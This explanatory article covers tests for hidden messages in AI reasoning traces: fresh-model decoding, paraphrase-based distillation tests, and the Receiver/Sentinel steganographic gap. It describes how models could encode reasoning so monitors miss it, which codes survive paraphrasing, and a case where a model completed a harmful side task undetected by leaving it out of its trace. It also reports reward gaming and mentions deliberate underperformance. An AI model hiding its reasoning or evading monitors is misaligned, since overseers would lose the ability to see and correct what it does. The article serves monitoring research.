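# Testing for Hidden Messages in AI Reasoning by Asking Another Model to Decode Them

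## What a fresh-model decoding test is

A fresh-model decoding test checks whether a text from one language model holds information that an ordinary reader would miss. The tester gives the text to a second model that took no part in writing it and asks for a particular value, such as a secret word, the answer to a problem, or a number that the first model had to work out along the way. If the second model recovers the value more often than it could without the text, the text held some information about it. The main reason to run such tests is that developers oversee their models partly by reading the reasoning they write down.

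That written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each pass through the network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result on a later pass and continue from there. When a calculation is long enough, a model of the usual design has to write out intermediate steps, which people can then read.

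Developers search reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour, usually with another model as the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's trace works far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs, and that most frontier reasoning models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects developers' recent admissions that some newer models are harder to monitor. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, along with a much greater ability to control what goes into its trace. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but found its traces legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

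A readable trace can still mislead. The model may settle on an answer and write the justification afterwards, or it may need the extra tokens for computation inside the network while the words describe something else. Davies and Bearman also list a possibility that directly concerns decoding tests: the choice of words, their order or their statistical pattern may carry content that natural reading does not pick up. A writer can often choose among several openings or synonyms that work equally well. If the writer and reader share a rule that assigns a value to each option, a choice that looks arbitrary carries hidden content.

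### The prisoners and the warden

The standard illustration of steganography comes from Simmons, who in 1983 described two prisoners planning an escape. In the version Hopper, Langford and von Ahn give in *Provably Secure Steganography*, Alice and Bob can communicate only through a channel that the warden reads. If the warden finds any code or encrypted message, both go into solitary confinement, so their messages must convey the plan while looking like ordinary prison chat. Unlike cryptography, which hides what a message contains, steganography hides the fact that there is a secret message.

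*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) applies the set-up to language models. The encoder (the model that wrote the text) plays Alice, and the overseer plays the warden. Bob may be a different model, another copy of the encoder, or the encoder itself a few hundred tokens later. A classical warden compares suspicious messages with known innocent ones. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for reasoning traces, because collecting innocent traces requires already knowing which traces hide something. A decoding test avoids the comparison by trying to recover the hidden message directly.

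Hidden content in text can involve quite different abilities, and Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separate them:

- Steganographic messaging means hiding a value that the writer already knows inside innocuous text. No computation happens in the hidden format.
- Encoded reasoning means computing step by step in text that others cannot read, with no need to look innocent. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a model, fine-tuned for the purpose, that writes its whole trace in a simple cipher. Anyone can see that the text is odd.
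- Steganographic reasoning means computing step by step inside text that appears to be about something else. This is the ability that would do most damage to monitoring, since the overseer would have neither readable reasoning nor a reason for suspicion.

Older papers often use "encoded reasoning" for steganographic reasoning too, which makes their results easy to misread. Schulz and colleagues tried to elicit messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning by giving examples in the prompt, by reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and by supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples). Models readily showed the first two under every method. On most tasks, they showed steganographic reasoning only with fine-tuning, where it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as messaging, and several models never learned it within the training budget. On one task, whose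 answers consist largely of arbitrary choices, it appeared under all three methods. Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

### The procedure

Details vary between experiments, but the test has five steps.

1. The tester fixes the payload and the set of values it can take. A closed set makes chance easy to state: with 16 equally likely values, blind guessing succeeds 1 time in 16, or 6.25%. With a free-form secret, somebody has to judge whether a guess is close enough, and chance becomes hard to pin down.
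2. The encoder writes the text. The tester may tell it to hide the payload, train it to do so, or set it an ordinary task and see what comes out. Many experiments use ordinary answers as stand-ins for traces. Schulz and colleagues, for instance, switched their models' reasoning off and elicited the hiding in the visible output, so that a model's limited control over its own trace would not get in the way.
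3. The tester removes any plain statement of the payload. The encoders in that study had to end with a line giving the result of their hidden computation, and the experimenters stripped the line before a monitor read the rest. A trace that mentions the answer halfway through, or sets out the last sum and leaves only the total blank, takes more cleaning. Any leftover lets the decoder score without decoding anything.
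4. A fresh model receives what remains, with or without the original question. Fresh means that it shares no conversation with the encoder, since a decoder that could look back at the encoder's instructions would simply find the secret there. It can be another copy of the same model or a different one.
5. The tester compares the guesses with the true values over many texts, then sets the resulting accuracy against chance and against the no-trace baseline, which is the decoder's accuracy when it gets the question but not the trace.

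The no-trace baseline is easy to leave out, and leaving it out can ruin the result. Suppose a decoder reads traces of arithmetic problems and names the right answer 70% of the time. That looks impressive until the same decoder, given only the problems, gets 68%. Anwar and colleagues build this subtraction into their measure of usable information, which for a given class of decoders is

best score with question and trace − best score with question alone.

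The score can be accuracy or anything else the tester cares about. Because the measure is relative to a class of decoders, it can be zero for a text full of information, such as a French text given to decoders that understand only English. Davies and Bearman recommend a similar subtraction for monitoring as a whole, comparing how well a monitor catches harmful behaviour when it has the trace with how well it does from actions alone.

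Schulz and colleagues use a similarly named baseline to measure how often the *encoder* answers correctly when it writes no reasoning. Their baseline helps show whether the encoder needed the reasoning text, while the no-trace baseline concerns whether the decoder needed it.

### What the decoder looks for

The payload can be a planted secret, a task answer or a hidden variable, and the same accuracy means something different in each case.

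A planted secret is a value that the tester picks at random and tells the encoder to hide. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, used random six-character strings. They told the encoder to hide the message from external monitors but keep it readable to a copy of itself that was expecting one. They told the decoder that a copy of itself was trying to send it a secret, and asked it to reply with only the secret. Planted secrets give the cleanest scoring because the tester knows the exact answer and, since the value is unrelated to the question, the no-trace baseline equals chance. The test is less realistic, however, because the encoder is following instructions to hide something, so the result doesn't show whether it would ever do so unasked.

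A task answer is the solution to the problem that the encoder was working on. Testers can look for it in ordinary traces without planting anything. But a good trace leads openly to its answer, so a decoder can recover the payload by following the visible steps and finishing the last one, without finding anything hidden. Testers can avoid this problem by looking for the answer to a *different* question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether a model's reasoning about one of two paired questions could carry information useful for the other. Under every reward scheme tried, the model gamed the reward instead, and deleting the reasoning about the first question did not change accuracy on the second. This check removes text and measures the encoder's own performance instead of using a fresh reader, but the target is the same.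 In a separate single-question setting, the model did learn to use backtracking words such as "wait" and "however" as private signals, which the paper treats as a weaker form of hidden computation.

A hidden variable is a value that the encoder computes or relies on without stating it. In one task from Schulz and colleagues, a ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves shuffles them, and the hidden variable is the ball's position after each move. The experimenters can score a decoder because they built the puzzle and know every position. With traces from real use, a tester often suspects what the model took into account but has no true value to score against.

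### Prompted and fine-tuned decoders

A prompted decoder gets only instructions, which can vary widely in how much they reveal. Some of Roger and Greenblatt's decoders had to guess which scheme a copy of the same model would have chosen. When Schulz and colleagues let a model invent its own scheme, they gave a fresh copy the full description of that scheme along with the text. Both are fresh-model tests, and both measure whether the decoder can apply a scheme, but only the test without a description also measures whether it can guess the scheme.

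A fine-tuned decoder is trained on many texts paired with their payloads, then tested on texts it has not seen. It can pick up a convention that nobody has described to it, or that nobody knows about. It needs labelled texts from the encoder being tested, and it will also learn any other regularity that helps it predict the payload. If hard problems tend to have large answers and long traces, for example, it can score above chance from length alone. It can also learn patterns in the questions, so a fair no-trace baseline needs its own decoder, fine-tuned on the questions without the traces. Comparing a fine-tuned decoder with a baseline that was only prompted would wrongly attribute to the trace any gain that came from the training.

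Usable information depends on the best decoder in a class, but a tester tries only a few. For a planted secret, the baseline is exactly chance, so the observed gain is a lower bound on what the class could extract, apart from sampling error. For a task answer, the baseline is also an estimate. A better prompt might raise both the baseline and the decoder's score, so the gain could grow or shrink.

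### Election dates behind bland phrases

Roger and Greenblatt's paper also contains an early demonstration of a hidden variable in GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. The model had to answer political questions to match the user's unstated views. Each user's biography gave a year of birth and stated whether the user liked or disliked the president elected when they were a certain age. The model had to add the numbers to get the election year, recall who won, and infer whether the user was liberal or conservative. Without intermediate steps, the fine-tuned model matched the user's views 54% of the time.

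The researchers then assigned a different bland sentence to each of the 18 US presidential elections from 1952 to 2020, and fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples to begin its answer with the sentence for the right year. For 1972 the sentence was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." Agreement rose to 80%. A control model trained to open with one of the 18 sentences at random did no better than the model that answered directly, so the gain came from the link between sentence and year rather than from having a few more words in which to compute. However, in 2 of the 6 training runs, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately.

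The case is borderline under the distinctions above. The text looks innocent and the model uses it to reach its answer, but it holds only one intermediate result, not a chain of them. Schulz and colleagues, who adapted their definition from this paper, know of no earlier work that demonstrates steganographic reasoning as they define it.

Roger and Greenblatt did not run a fresh-model test on these openings, but it is fairly clear how one would go. Somebody with the table of phrases can read off the year, but to anyone else the opening looks like a promise to think carefully. The pairing is arbitrary, so nothing in "deliberate over the matter at hand" points to 1972, and a prompted decoder that gets only the sentence should score about 1 in 18. A decoder fine-tuned on a few hundred labelled answers would have only 18 pairs to learn. A decoder that also gets the user's biography could add the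 age to the birth year and get the date without using the opening, and only the no-trace baseline would reveal this.

### From a score to a number of bits

An accuracy of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how many values were possible. Converting scores to bits makes different tests comparable, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The conversion uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory that relates a guesser's error rate to the uncertainty that remains after the guess.

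Take a payload with 16 equally likely values and a decoder that is right half the time. Before any guess the uncertainty is log2(16) = 4 bits. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain what remains afterwards by splitting it in two. First ask whether the guess is right. At 50% accuracy that is a coin toss, worth 1 bit. If the guess is wrong, which happens half the time, at most 15 values remain, worth log2(15), or about 3.91 bits. The remaining uncertainty is thus at most 1 + 0.5 × 3.91 bits, and the guess carries at least

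4 − 1 − 0.5 × log2(15) ≈ 1.05 bits

about the payload. In general, for M equally likely values and accuracy a, the floor is log2(M) − H(a) − (1 − a) × log2(M − 1), where H(a) = a × log2(1/a) + (1 − a) × log2(1/(1 − a)) is the uncertainty over whether the guess is right. A rougher version of the inequality, common in textbooks, gives 1.0 bit for the same case.

So far this concerns the guess, and the tester wants to know about the text. The link is the data processing inequality: if the decoder's only access to the payload is through the text, its guess cannot carry more information about the payload than the text does. So the text, too, carries at least 1.05 bits. For 16 values the floor rises slowly at first:

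| Decoder's accuracy | Least information in the text |
|---|---|
| 6.25% (chance) | 0 bits |
| 25% | 0.26 bits |
| 50% | 1.05 bits |
| 75% | 2.21 bits |
| 100% | 4 bits |

These figures assume that the tester knows the decoder's true accuracy. If the decoder guesses correctly 10 times out of 20 when chance is 1 in 16, luck is very unlikely to explain the result. But the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 30% to 70%, so the floor ranges from roughly 0.4 to 1.9 bits.

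Letting the decoder see the question also changes what its guess shows about the text. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the data processing inequality for that case, in which the guess can carry no more information about the payload than the question and text carry together. If the payload is a random secret, the question adds nothing and the calculation still holds. If the payload is a task answer, all 1.05 bits might come from the decoder solving the problem itself, which the no-trace baseline is meant to detect.

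Roger and Greenblatt used the same formula to estimate how much information their hiding schemes could transmit, noting that it gives an underestimate because it treats every imperfect recovery as a total loss. Measuring in bits also let them express the result as a density. After a weaker model had paraphrased the answers, under the right conditions, even their best schemes carried on average no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, which is less than the 4 bits needed to encode one choice among 16 openings.

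### Success and failure

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on how much information the text carries about the secret, but no upper bound. If the decoder performs at chance, the lower bound is zero bits, which holds for any text, including one that spells out a secret in a code the decoder does not know. A score well above a proper baseline establishes that the information is present in a form this decoder can read. It does not establish whether the encoder put the information there to be found, whether the encoder used it, or whether it is simply a by-product of visible reasoning.

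Views differ on what an overseer should conclude when a fresh model recovers the payload or fails to, and they differ most about failure. On one view, a miss by a capable decoder is real evidence that nothing is there. On another, the only useful evidence is a comparison between a reader that may know the convention and a similar one that does not, a difference that Anwar and colleagues call the steganographic gap. On a third, a miss shows very little, because the test cannot distinguish an empty text from one whose convention or key the decoder lacks. Part of the answer depends on whether copies of a model would choose the same convention without agreeing on one, as people told to meet in a strange city may both go to the main station (a focal point, in game theory). Roger and Greenblatt's phrase table is a difficult case for anyone who trusts a miss, because its 18 arbitrary pairings would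 be enough to leave a prompted decoder at chance even though the payload is in the first sentence.

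## The view that a failed decoding is evidence of no hidden payload

A failed decoding counts against a payload to the extent that the decoder would have found one if it were there. In terms of odds:

odds of a payload after a miss = odds before × (chance of a miss with a payload ÷ chance of a miss without one).

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a trace holds a payload, and the decoder wrongly reports a payload in 5% of empty traces. If the decoder would find a real payload 80% of the time, a failed decoding lowers the probability to about 2.3%. If it would find one 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 8.6%. The tester can measure the detection rate for planted codes, but has to argue that the decoder would have found a code that nobody has seen.

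The best argument for this view is that a model reasoning in code has to read that code later in the same trace, so a network of the same design is able to apply the convention. A decoder that starts from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and trains on thousands of the encoder's traces therefore has a good chance of learning the convention. If even that decoder gains nothing from the supposed code, the code is probably absent or useless. This argument does not cover a message that the encoder writes for someone else and never uses itself.

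### Looking for lost performance

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), by Fabien Roger, applies this idea without trying to read a message. A model might, for example, store one bit by choosing a bulleted list over a numbered one, then use that bit later in its reasoning. If such codes help a model reach right answers, a model that learns from reworded traces should get fewer answers right. The tester doesn't need to know the payload or the convention.

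Roger took 10,000 traces in which an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a version saved partway through training) had solved a mathematics problem correctly, and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. Roger then trained two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases. The base model had learned to predict text but had not yet had the reinforcement learning that produced the original traces. Training a model to imitate another's output is called distillation, so this is called a "distillation test". Each copy then wrote its own traces, in the style it had learned, for problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and Roger compared their accuracy over 1,500 answers.

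The paraphraser had instructions to standardise the text, and it sampled its wording with some randomness. Either feature can destroy a code based on list style, since the code is lost if the paraphraser always uses bullets or picks a style at random. The code would survive in reverse if the paraphraser simply swapped every numbered list for a bulleted one and vice versa.

The two copies scored almost the same. An estimate Roger later gave implies a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, while removing the reasoning lowered the score by more than 50 points. So the traces improved the score a great deal, and very little of that improvement depended on anything the paraphraser removed.

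Several variations point the same way, with some rough edges:

- Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They scored much lower overall, but about equally on originals and paraphrases.
- Paraphrasing the traces in chunks, which made the style less consistent, gave somewhat worse results, especially for small models. The comparison is not exact. In the main experiment Roger had dropped about 10% of the traces because the paraphrase was at least 25% longer or shorter than the original, and the chunked version skipped that filter.
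- A weaker base model that learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did no better than one that answered directly. The benefit of a trace therefore came from its content, not just from having more tokens in which to compute.
- Deleting 5% of the words at random from the training traces lowered that weaker model's accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. Originals and paraphrases suffered equally.

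Roger calls the word-deletion result ambiguous, because damaged text is hard for base models to imitate whether or not it contains a code. Still, deletion hurt the originals and the paraphrases equally, which is mildly reassuring. If the originals had relied on a fragile code as well as on their plain meaning, deletion should have hurt them more.

A test like this can catch codes that a prompted decoder would miss. Roger and Greenblatt's model, for example, encoded an election year in its choice of bland opening sentence. If a paraphraser turned all 18 openings into the same sentence, a model trained on the result should lose the accuracy that the code had added, and the tester would see the drop without knowing which opening stood for which year. But if the paraphraser gave each opening its own recognisable variant, the new model could learn which variant stood for which year, and the test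 would find nothing.

### How much encoded reasoning the result allows

In discussing the result, Roger offered a rough limit on how much accuracy could come from encoded reasoning. It starts from a judgement. Having looked at the paraphrases, Roger would have been very surprised if they had not broken at least 20% of any link between the wording of a trace and the reasoning that followed. Suppose the code contributes E points of accuracy and paraphrasing removes at least a fifth of that. The copy trained on paraphrases should then score at least E/5 points lower, so

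E ≤ 5 × gap ≈ 7 points.

Roger did not find 7 points very frightening compared with the 50 or more that reasoning adds in total. But the estimate depends heavily on the gap. A gap of about 5 points on some future model would worry Roger a great deal, because five times that is 25 points, half the total benefit of reasoning.

The 20% figure is a guess, and the calculation also assumes that the damage is proportional to the signals lost. A code with some repetition could lose a fifth of its signals and none of its content. Multiplying the measured gap by five also multiplies its sampling error by five. If both copies answered about 90% of 1,500 problems correctly, the difference between them would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 2 points either way (less if they faced the same problems). A measured gap of 1.4 points would then be compatible with a true gap of 3.5, and the limit would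 rise to about 17 points, which is not negligible but is still well under half of 50.

Roger also pointed out that a little visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points, and further reasoning might add little accuracy. A model could then do a lot of encoded reasoning for a small gain in score. Roger most wanted to know whether a model can think about something without leaking anything about it, which accuracy measures only indirectly.

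### How a paraphrase can mislead

Anwar and colleagues criticise the test on three grounds. The paraphrase may preserve the code, the base model may fail to learn the code from the originals, and a gap in accuracy may have causes other than a code. The first two would produce a false negative, missing a code that is present, while the third would produce a false alarm.

Roger acknowledged that a paraphrase might change the text too little, or change it in a reversible way. In one published example, the model correctly calculates the cosecant of 330 degrees as −2, then repeatedly writes "Actually, hang on" and checks again. The paraphrase keeps the same equations in the same order and stops to check at the same points, but introduces the checks with stock phrases. This would remove a private signal in the choice between "actually" and "hang on", but not a code based on when the model stops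 to check or which approach it tries first.

Roger calls this second possibility semantic encoded reasoning and agrees that paraphrasing would not remove it. Roger guesses that current models do as little of it as of the kind that depends on wording. The distillation test does not directly support that guess, so the result should be less reassuring to readers who think codes are more likely to be in the choice of steps than in punctuation.

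A related concern is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used to paraphrase its successor's text, might share a convention with the newer model and preserve it. Roger agreed that this choice was not ideal, but would be very surprised if the older model could recognise and keep the newer one's code. Alternatives were limited because it was hard to get Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to paraphrase long texts at all.

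If the base model never learns the code, both copies end up reasoning in plain language and score the same, even though the encoder reasoned differently. This could realistically happen, since some training runs in the election experiment failed to learn even that short table, and Schulz and colleagues found steganographic reasoning hard to teach. However, the shared starting weights may help the base model learn the code, as they seem to in subliminal learning, where a model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated text. Comparing the copy trained on originals with the encoder itself would be a useful check. If the two score equally well, the copy has learned everything that matters for accuracy. If the copy does worse, the cause could be a failure to learn the code or the small amount of fine-tuning.

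A code might also go undetected if it helps the model learn to solve problems but is no longer needed once the skill exists and can be imitated. A copy trained on paraphrases would then benefit from progress that the code had made possible. Roger raises this possibility, and adds that it would be surprising for a code to be useful during learning but unnecessary for high performance afterwards.

A base model may do worse on paraphrases for reasons unrelated to hidden messages, such as having rarely seen text in that style. Roger tried to limit this by asking for very common formatting. The paraphraser also made mistakes. In the cosecant problem, it replaced a plan to double-check a correct answer with "This is wrong", and the copy trained on such text went on to reject correct steps of its own. One chunked paraphrase contains the sentence "This doesn't help with X", apparently an unfilled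 template. Such flaws make a large performance gap hard to interpret, but a small gap is more impressive because the copy trained on paraphrases kept up despite learning from worse text.

Paraphrasing each paragraph while the encoder is still working, so that it has to continue from the reworded version, would test the encoder directly, without a base model having to learn anything. But a drop in accuracy might show only that the interruptions were distracting. In an exploratory run, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any rewording, cut accuracy on MATH by 7 points, about five times the gap in the distillation test.

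The choice of task also limits what can be concluded from the result. A model that can write as much as it likes about a mathematics problem has little reason to compress its reasoning into a code. Roger replied that there was some control over the length of the model's traces, although the traces in the experiment came from runs with a relatively generous allowance. Roger thinks the experiment mostly rules out the prediction that models would do a lot of hidden reasoning even under mild pressure on length, because English is so inefficient. Repeating the test with tighter limits would be more informative.

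### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has since used the test on more capable models and published the results in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety testing at release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on "ruling out" encoded content, as does the card for Claude Mythos Preview. In both cases, Anthropic trained the base model of the system under test on traces from an earlier checkpoint of that system.

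| Encoder | Traces | Paraphraser | Test problems | Originals against paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH | about 1.4 points apart |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025, a school competition | "very similar" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own benchmark | about 0.2 points apart |

The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Section 4b*, an independent summary of the card, which estimates the scores from the card's chart at roughly 86.4% and 86.6%. With empty traces the score was 16.3%, so reasoning added about 70 points. If Roger's factor of five still applies, encoded reasoning accounts for about 1 of those points.

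For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the paraphrasing prompt because the original paraphraser too often repeated large chunks of the text. Anthropic used the same improved paraphraser for Mythos Preview. Any code in a repeated chunk would have survived the original paraphrasing, so the older test is weaker than the newer ones.

Neither test used the finished model, because repeating the work would have taken too many resources. Anthropic expects that the results would have been similar. It argues that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually and that most of the reinforcement learning had already happened by the checkpoint. In the card, it concludes only that most of the information Mythos Preview uses from its traces on mathematics tasks is likely understandable to humans. It adds that the model may still leave out things a monitor would want to know.

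In its alignment risk update for the same model, Anthropic goes further and says the test demonstrates that, in mathematics, the model does not use its reasoning text in ways that humans cannot read. That claim is stronger than the evidence, which concerns only what the paraphraser removed and whether removing it affected accuracy.

In the risk update, Anthropic says it has "little confidence" that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims only that Mythos Preview does not reliably hide or misrepresent the step-by-step reasoning that takes place in the text. Anthropic argues that if a topic does not appear legibly in the trace, the trace is probably not helping the model think about it. Any such thinking has to happen inside single passes through the network, which limits how sophisticated it can be. Mythos Preview should therefore be much worse at carrying out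 a complex plan covertly than openly, if the plan requires sequential reasoning. Anthropic concedes that some harmful behaviour, such as subtly underperforming on a test, may not require much sequential reasoning.

A null result is most useful to an overseer as evidence that anything the trace omits is fairly simple, even though the trace may be incomplete. But this inference depends on the test being valid beyond mathematics, and Anthropic has no broad assessment of which dangerous tasks the model can do without extended reasoning.

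The weaker base model in Roger's 2025 experiment gained nothing from counting to 3,000, but Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview, like other recent Claude models, gets a limited benefit from meaningless filler such as a repeated "1 2 3". The model seems to use the extra passes to compute several things in parallel. No decoder could recover this computation from the filler, because the filler does not encode it. Anthropic considers the risk much lower than that of encoded reasoning, since the hidden computation cannot proceed from one step to the next across tokens.

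Training errors slightly complicate the evidence. Developers generally try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its trace, because this might teach it to make its reasoning look good. For Opus 4.6, a technical fault let the reward depend on the trace in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. For Mythos Preview the figure was 8%, and Anthropic does not know whether this significantly affected the model's reasoning. The contents pages of two later Anthropic *System Cards* (2026), one for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (two configurations of one model) and one for Claude Opus 5, list no test for encoded content. The Mythos 5 card describes that model's reasoning as somewhat denser and more full of jargon than its predecessors', which makes an up-to-date result more desirable.

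### Limited control over the trace

Models have also had trouble shaping their reasoning traces on request, which is a separate reason to take a failed decoding as evidence of no payload. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models answering difficult questions rarely followed simple instructions about their reasoning, such as not to mention a certain keyword. A model that struggles to keep one word out of its trace seems unlikely to carry out a calculation in a code hidden inside innocent-looking prose, so the odds of a payload should be low even before anyone tries to decode the trace.

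This argument is considerably weaker for newer models. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran most of the same evaluation on three Claude models, and Anthropic published the institute's findings in the Mythos 5 card. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the instructions 30% of the time, Mythos 5 64% and Mythos Preview 78%. OpenAI has also reported much greater control in GPT-6 Astra.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 scored much higher with the institute's tuned prompt than with the one from Chen and colleagues, although Mythos Preview did not. Anthropic had used the untuned prompt in its earlier card for Opus 4.8, and it now warns that default evaluations can substantially understate what a model can do. Some older models may also have scored low because of the prompt.

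Still, avoiding a word is much easier than computing in a code, so a score of 64% or 78% does not show that these models can compute in one. The low scores also never ruled out a code that developed in training, because reinforcement learning could reward a useful quirk of wording without giving the model any ability to produce it on request. The distillation test is better suited to that case because it can be used to find any code that improves accuracy, intended or not. Evidence about control is mainly relevant to deliberate concealment, where the newer models have improved.

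So far, models seem to conceal things by leaving them out. In SHADE-Arena, an evaluation in which a model must complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4 to 5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, the highest rate Anthropic had seen. It did so by keeping its reasoning trace on the main task and not mentioning the side task. Anthropic reports that an optimised prompt later raised Mythos 5's success rate from near zero to 9.2%, with the model using the same method. The UK institute found that Mythos 5 could often do both tasks with no written reasoning. A decoder that finds no payload in a trace that omits the side task may well be right, but its finding does not help the overseer discover that task.

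## The view that only a comparison between two readers is informative

Anwar and colleagues think that one decoder's score is weak evidence of whether a text hides a message. The decoder may succeed because the message is in plain English, or fail because there is no message to find. They would give the same text to a Receiver, which may know the encoding convention, and to a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. If the text helps the Receiver more than the Sentinel, it probably contains something that only the Receiver can use.

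### Why appearance is a poor guide

A common way to look for hidden reasoning is to ask a person or a model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues object that this check can flag harmless text and miss coded text. Training sometimes leaves a model with strange habits of wording that serve no purpose. Some encoding methods also pick words so that the coded text has exactly the same statistical distribution as ordinary output, so no inspection of the text alone can expose the code.

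Anwar and colleagues give as an example of odd text a passage that Schoen and colleagues published in 2025 from a reasoning trace of OpenAI's o3. The wording is so unusual that a reader might well suspect a code, but Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether the passage is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. A judge looking for strangeness would flag it either way.

A comparison would test whether o3 gets more out of the passage than a similar model does. If o3 answered some question better after rereading the passage, while the other model gained nothing, the odd words would probably be helping o3. If both models gained equally, the wording would hide nothing that mattered to that question, however strange it looked. Anwar and colleagues did not use o3 in their experiments, so their results don't settle this case.

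### Information that a reader can use

The comparison relies on usable information, which is how much a text improves the best score that any decoder in a given class can achieve. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea, with the example of intercepted enemy messages in cipher. By Shannon's standard measure, the messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are close to worthless to anyone else.

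Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class of predictors, V. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible value of the payload Y, and its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the true value. Write H(Y) for the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve without the text Z, and H(Y | Z) for the lowest with it. The usable information is the difference:

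I(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

For a payload with 16 equally likely values, the best predictor without the text gives each value a probability of 1/16, so its penalty is log2(16) = 4 bits. If V contains a predictor that can read the code, the penalty with the text falls to zero and the usable information is 4 bits. If no predictor in V can learn anything about the payload from the text, the usable information is 0 bits. The definition requires V to include predictors that ignore the text, so usable information cannot be negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the measure is the same as Shannon's.

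Computation can therefore create usable information. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it lets a reader who understands only plain language use the message. So the data processing inequality holds for Shannon information but not for usable information. A decoder may fail only because it lacked a step of computation it needed.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a tester can estimate usable information reliably from enough samples if V is not too flexible. The proof assumes that the tester searches properly for the best predictor in V, but with language models, a tester usually tries a few prompts and hopes that one is close to the best.

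Anwar and colleagues mostly use accuracy instead of the logarithmic penalty, partly because comparing probabilities across language models is unreliable. Usable information of 0.30 then means the text raised accuracy by 30 percentage points.

### The steganographic gap

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' gains:

gap = Receiver's usable information − Sentinel's usable information.

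The normalised gap divides this by the Receiver's gain:

normalised gap = 1 − (Sentinel's usable information ÷ Receiver's usable information).

A normalised gap of 0 means the Sentinel benefits as much as the Receiver, and a gap of 1 means only the Receiver benefits. Each reader's benefit is measured against its own baseline without the trace. When the text is a reasoning trace, the encoder usually serves as the Receiver and reads its own trace in a new conversation. Both readers get the same prompts, which tell them to answer immediately so that they rely on the trace instead of solving the problem themselves.

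The normalised gap is meaningless if the Receiver gains nothing and unreliable if it gains little. Gains of 2 points and 1 point give the same normalised gap, 0.5, as gains of 60 and 30, but sampling error could easily produce the smaller pair.

The measure includes the older problem of the prisoners' warden as a special case. Suppose half of all messages are coded, and both readers must say whether a given message is coded. The Receiver always knows, so seeing the message raises its accuracy from 1/2 to 1. The best possible warden reaches (1 + T)/2, where T is the total variation distance between coded and innocent messages (0 if their distributions are identical, 1 if they never overlap). The warden gains T/2 and the Receiver gains 1/2, so the normalised gap is 1 − T. A perfectly disguised code has T = 0 and a gap of 1. Nobody has labels showing which real traces are coded, so the experiments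 ask the readers for something else, such as the answer to a problem.

### Codewords for coin flips

In the clearest experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a puzzle in which a model tracks a coin through up to eight flips and reports whether it ends on heads or tails. They used reinforcement learning to train three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One reasoned normally, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails.

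The prompts gave the models their codewords, and the reward penalised any mention of heads or tails. Even so, the model with the larger codebook ended up using only one word per side unless it was given a bonus for variety. With the bonus, it sometimes wrote out codewords without doing any reasoning, so the researchers added a penalty for using too many codewords.

Take the model with four codewords as the Receiver. Its own trace raised its accuracy by 0.52, about as much as possible on a question where guessing is right half the time. When the Sun-and-Moon model served as the Sentinel, the same traces raised its accuracy by 0.37. The normalised gap is

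1 − 0.37 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.29,

so the Sentinel missed a little under a third of what the trace offered. With the model that had no codeword training as the Sentinel, the gap rose to 0.92. When a model served as both Receiver and Sentinel, the gap was about zero, as it should be.

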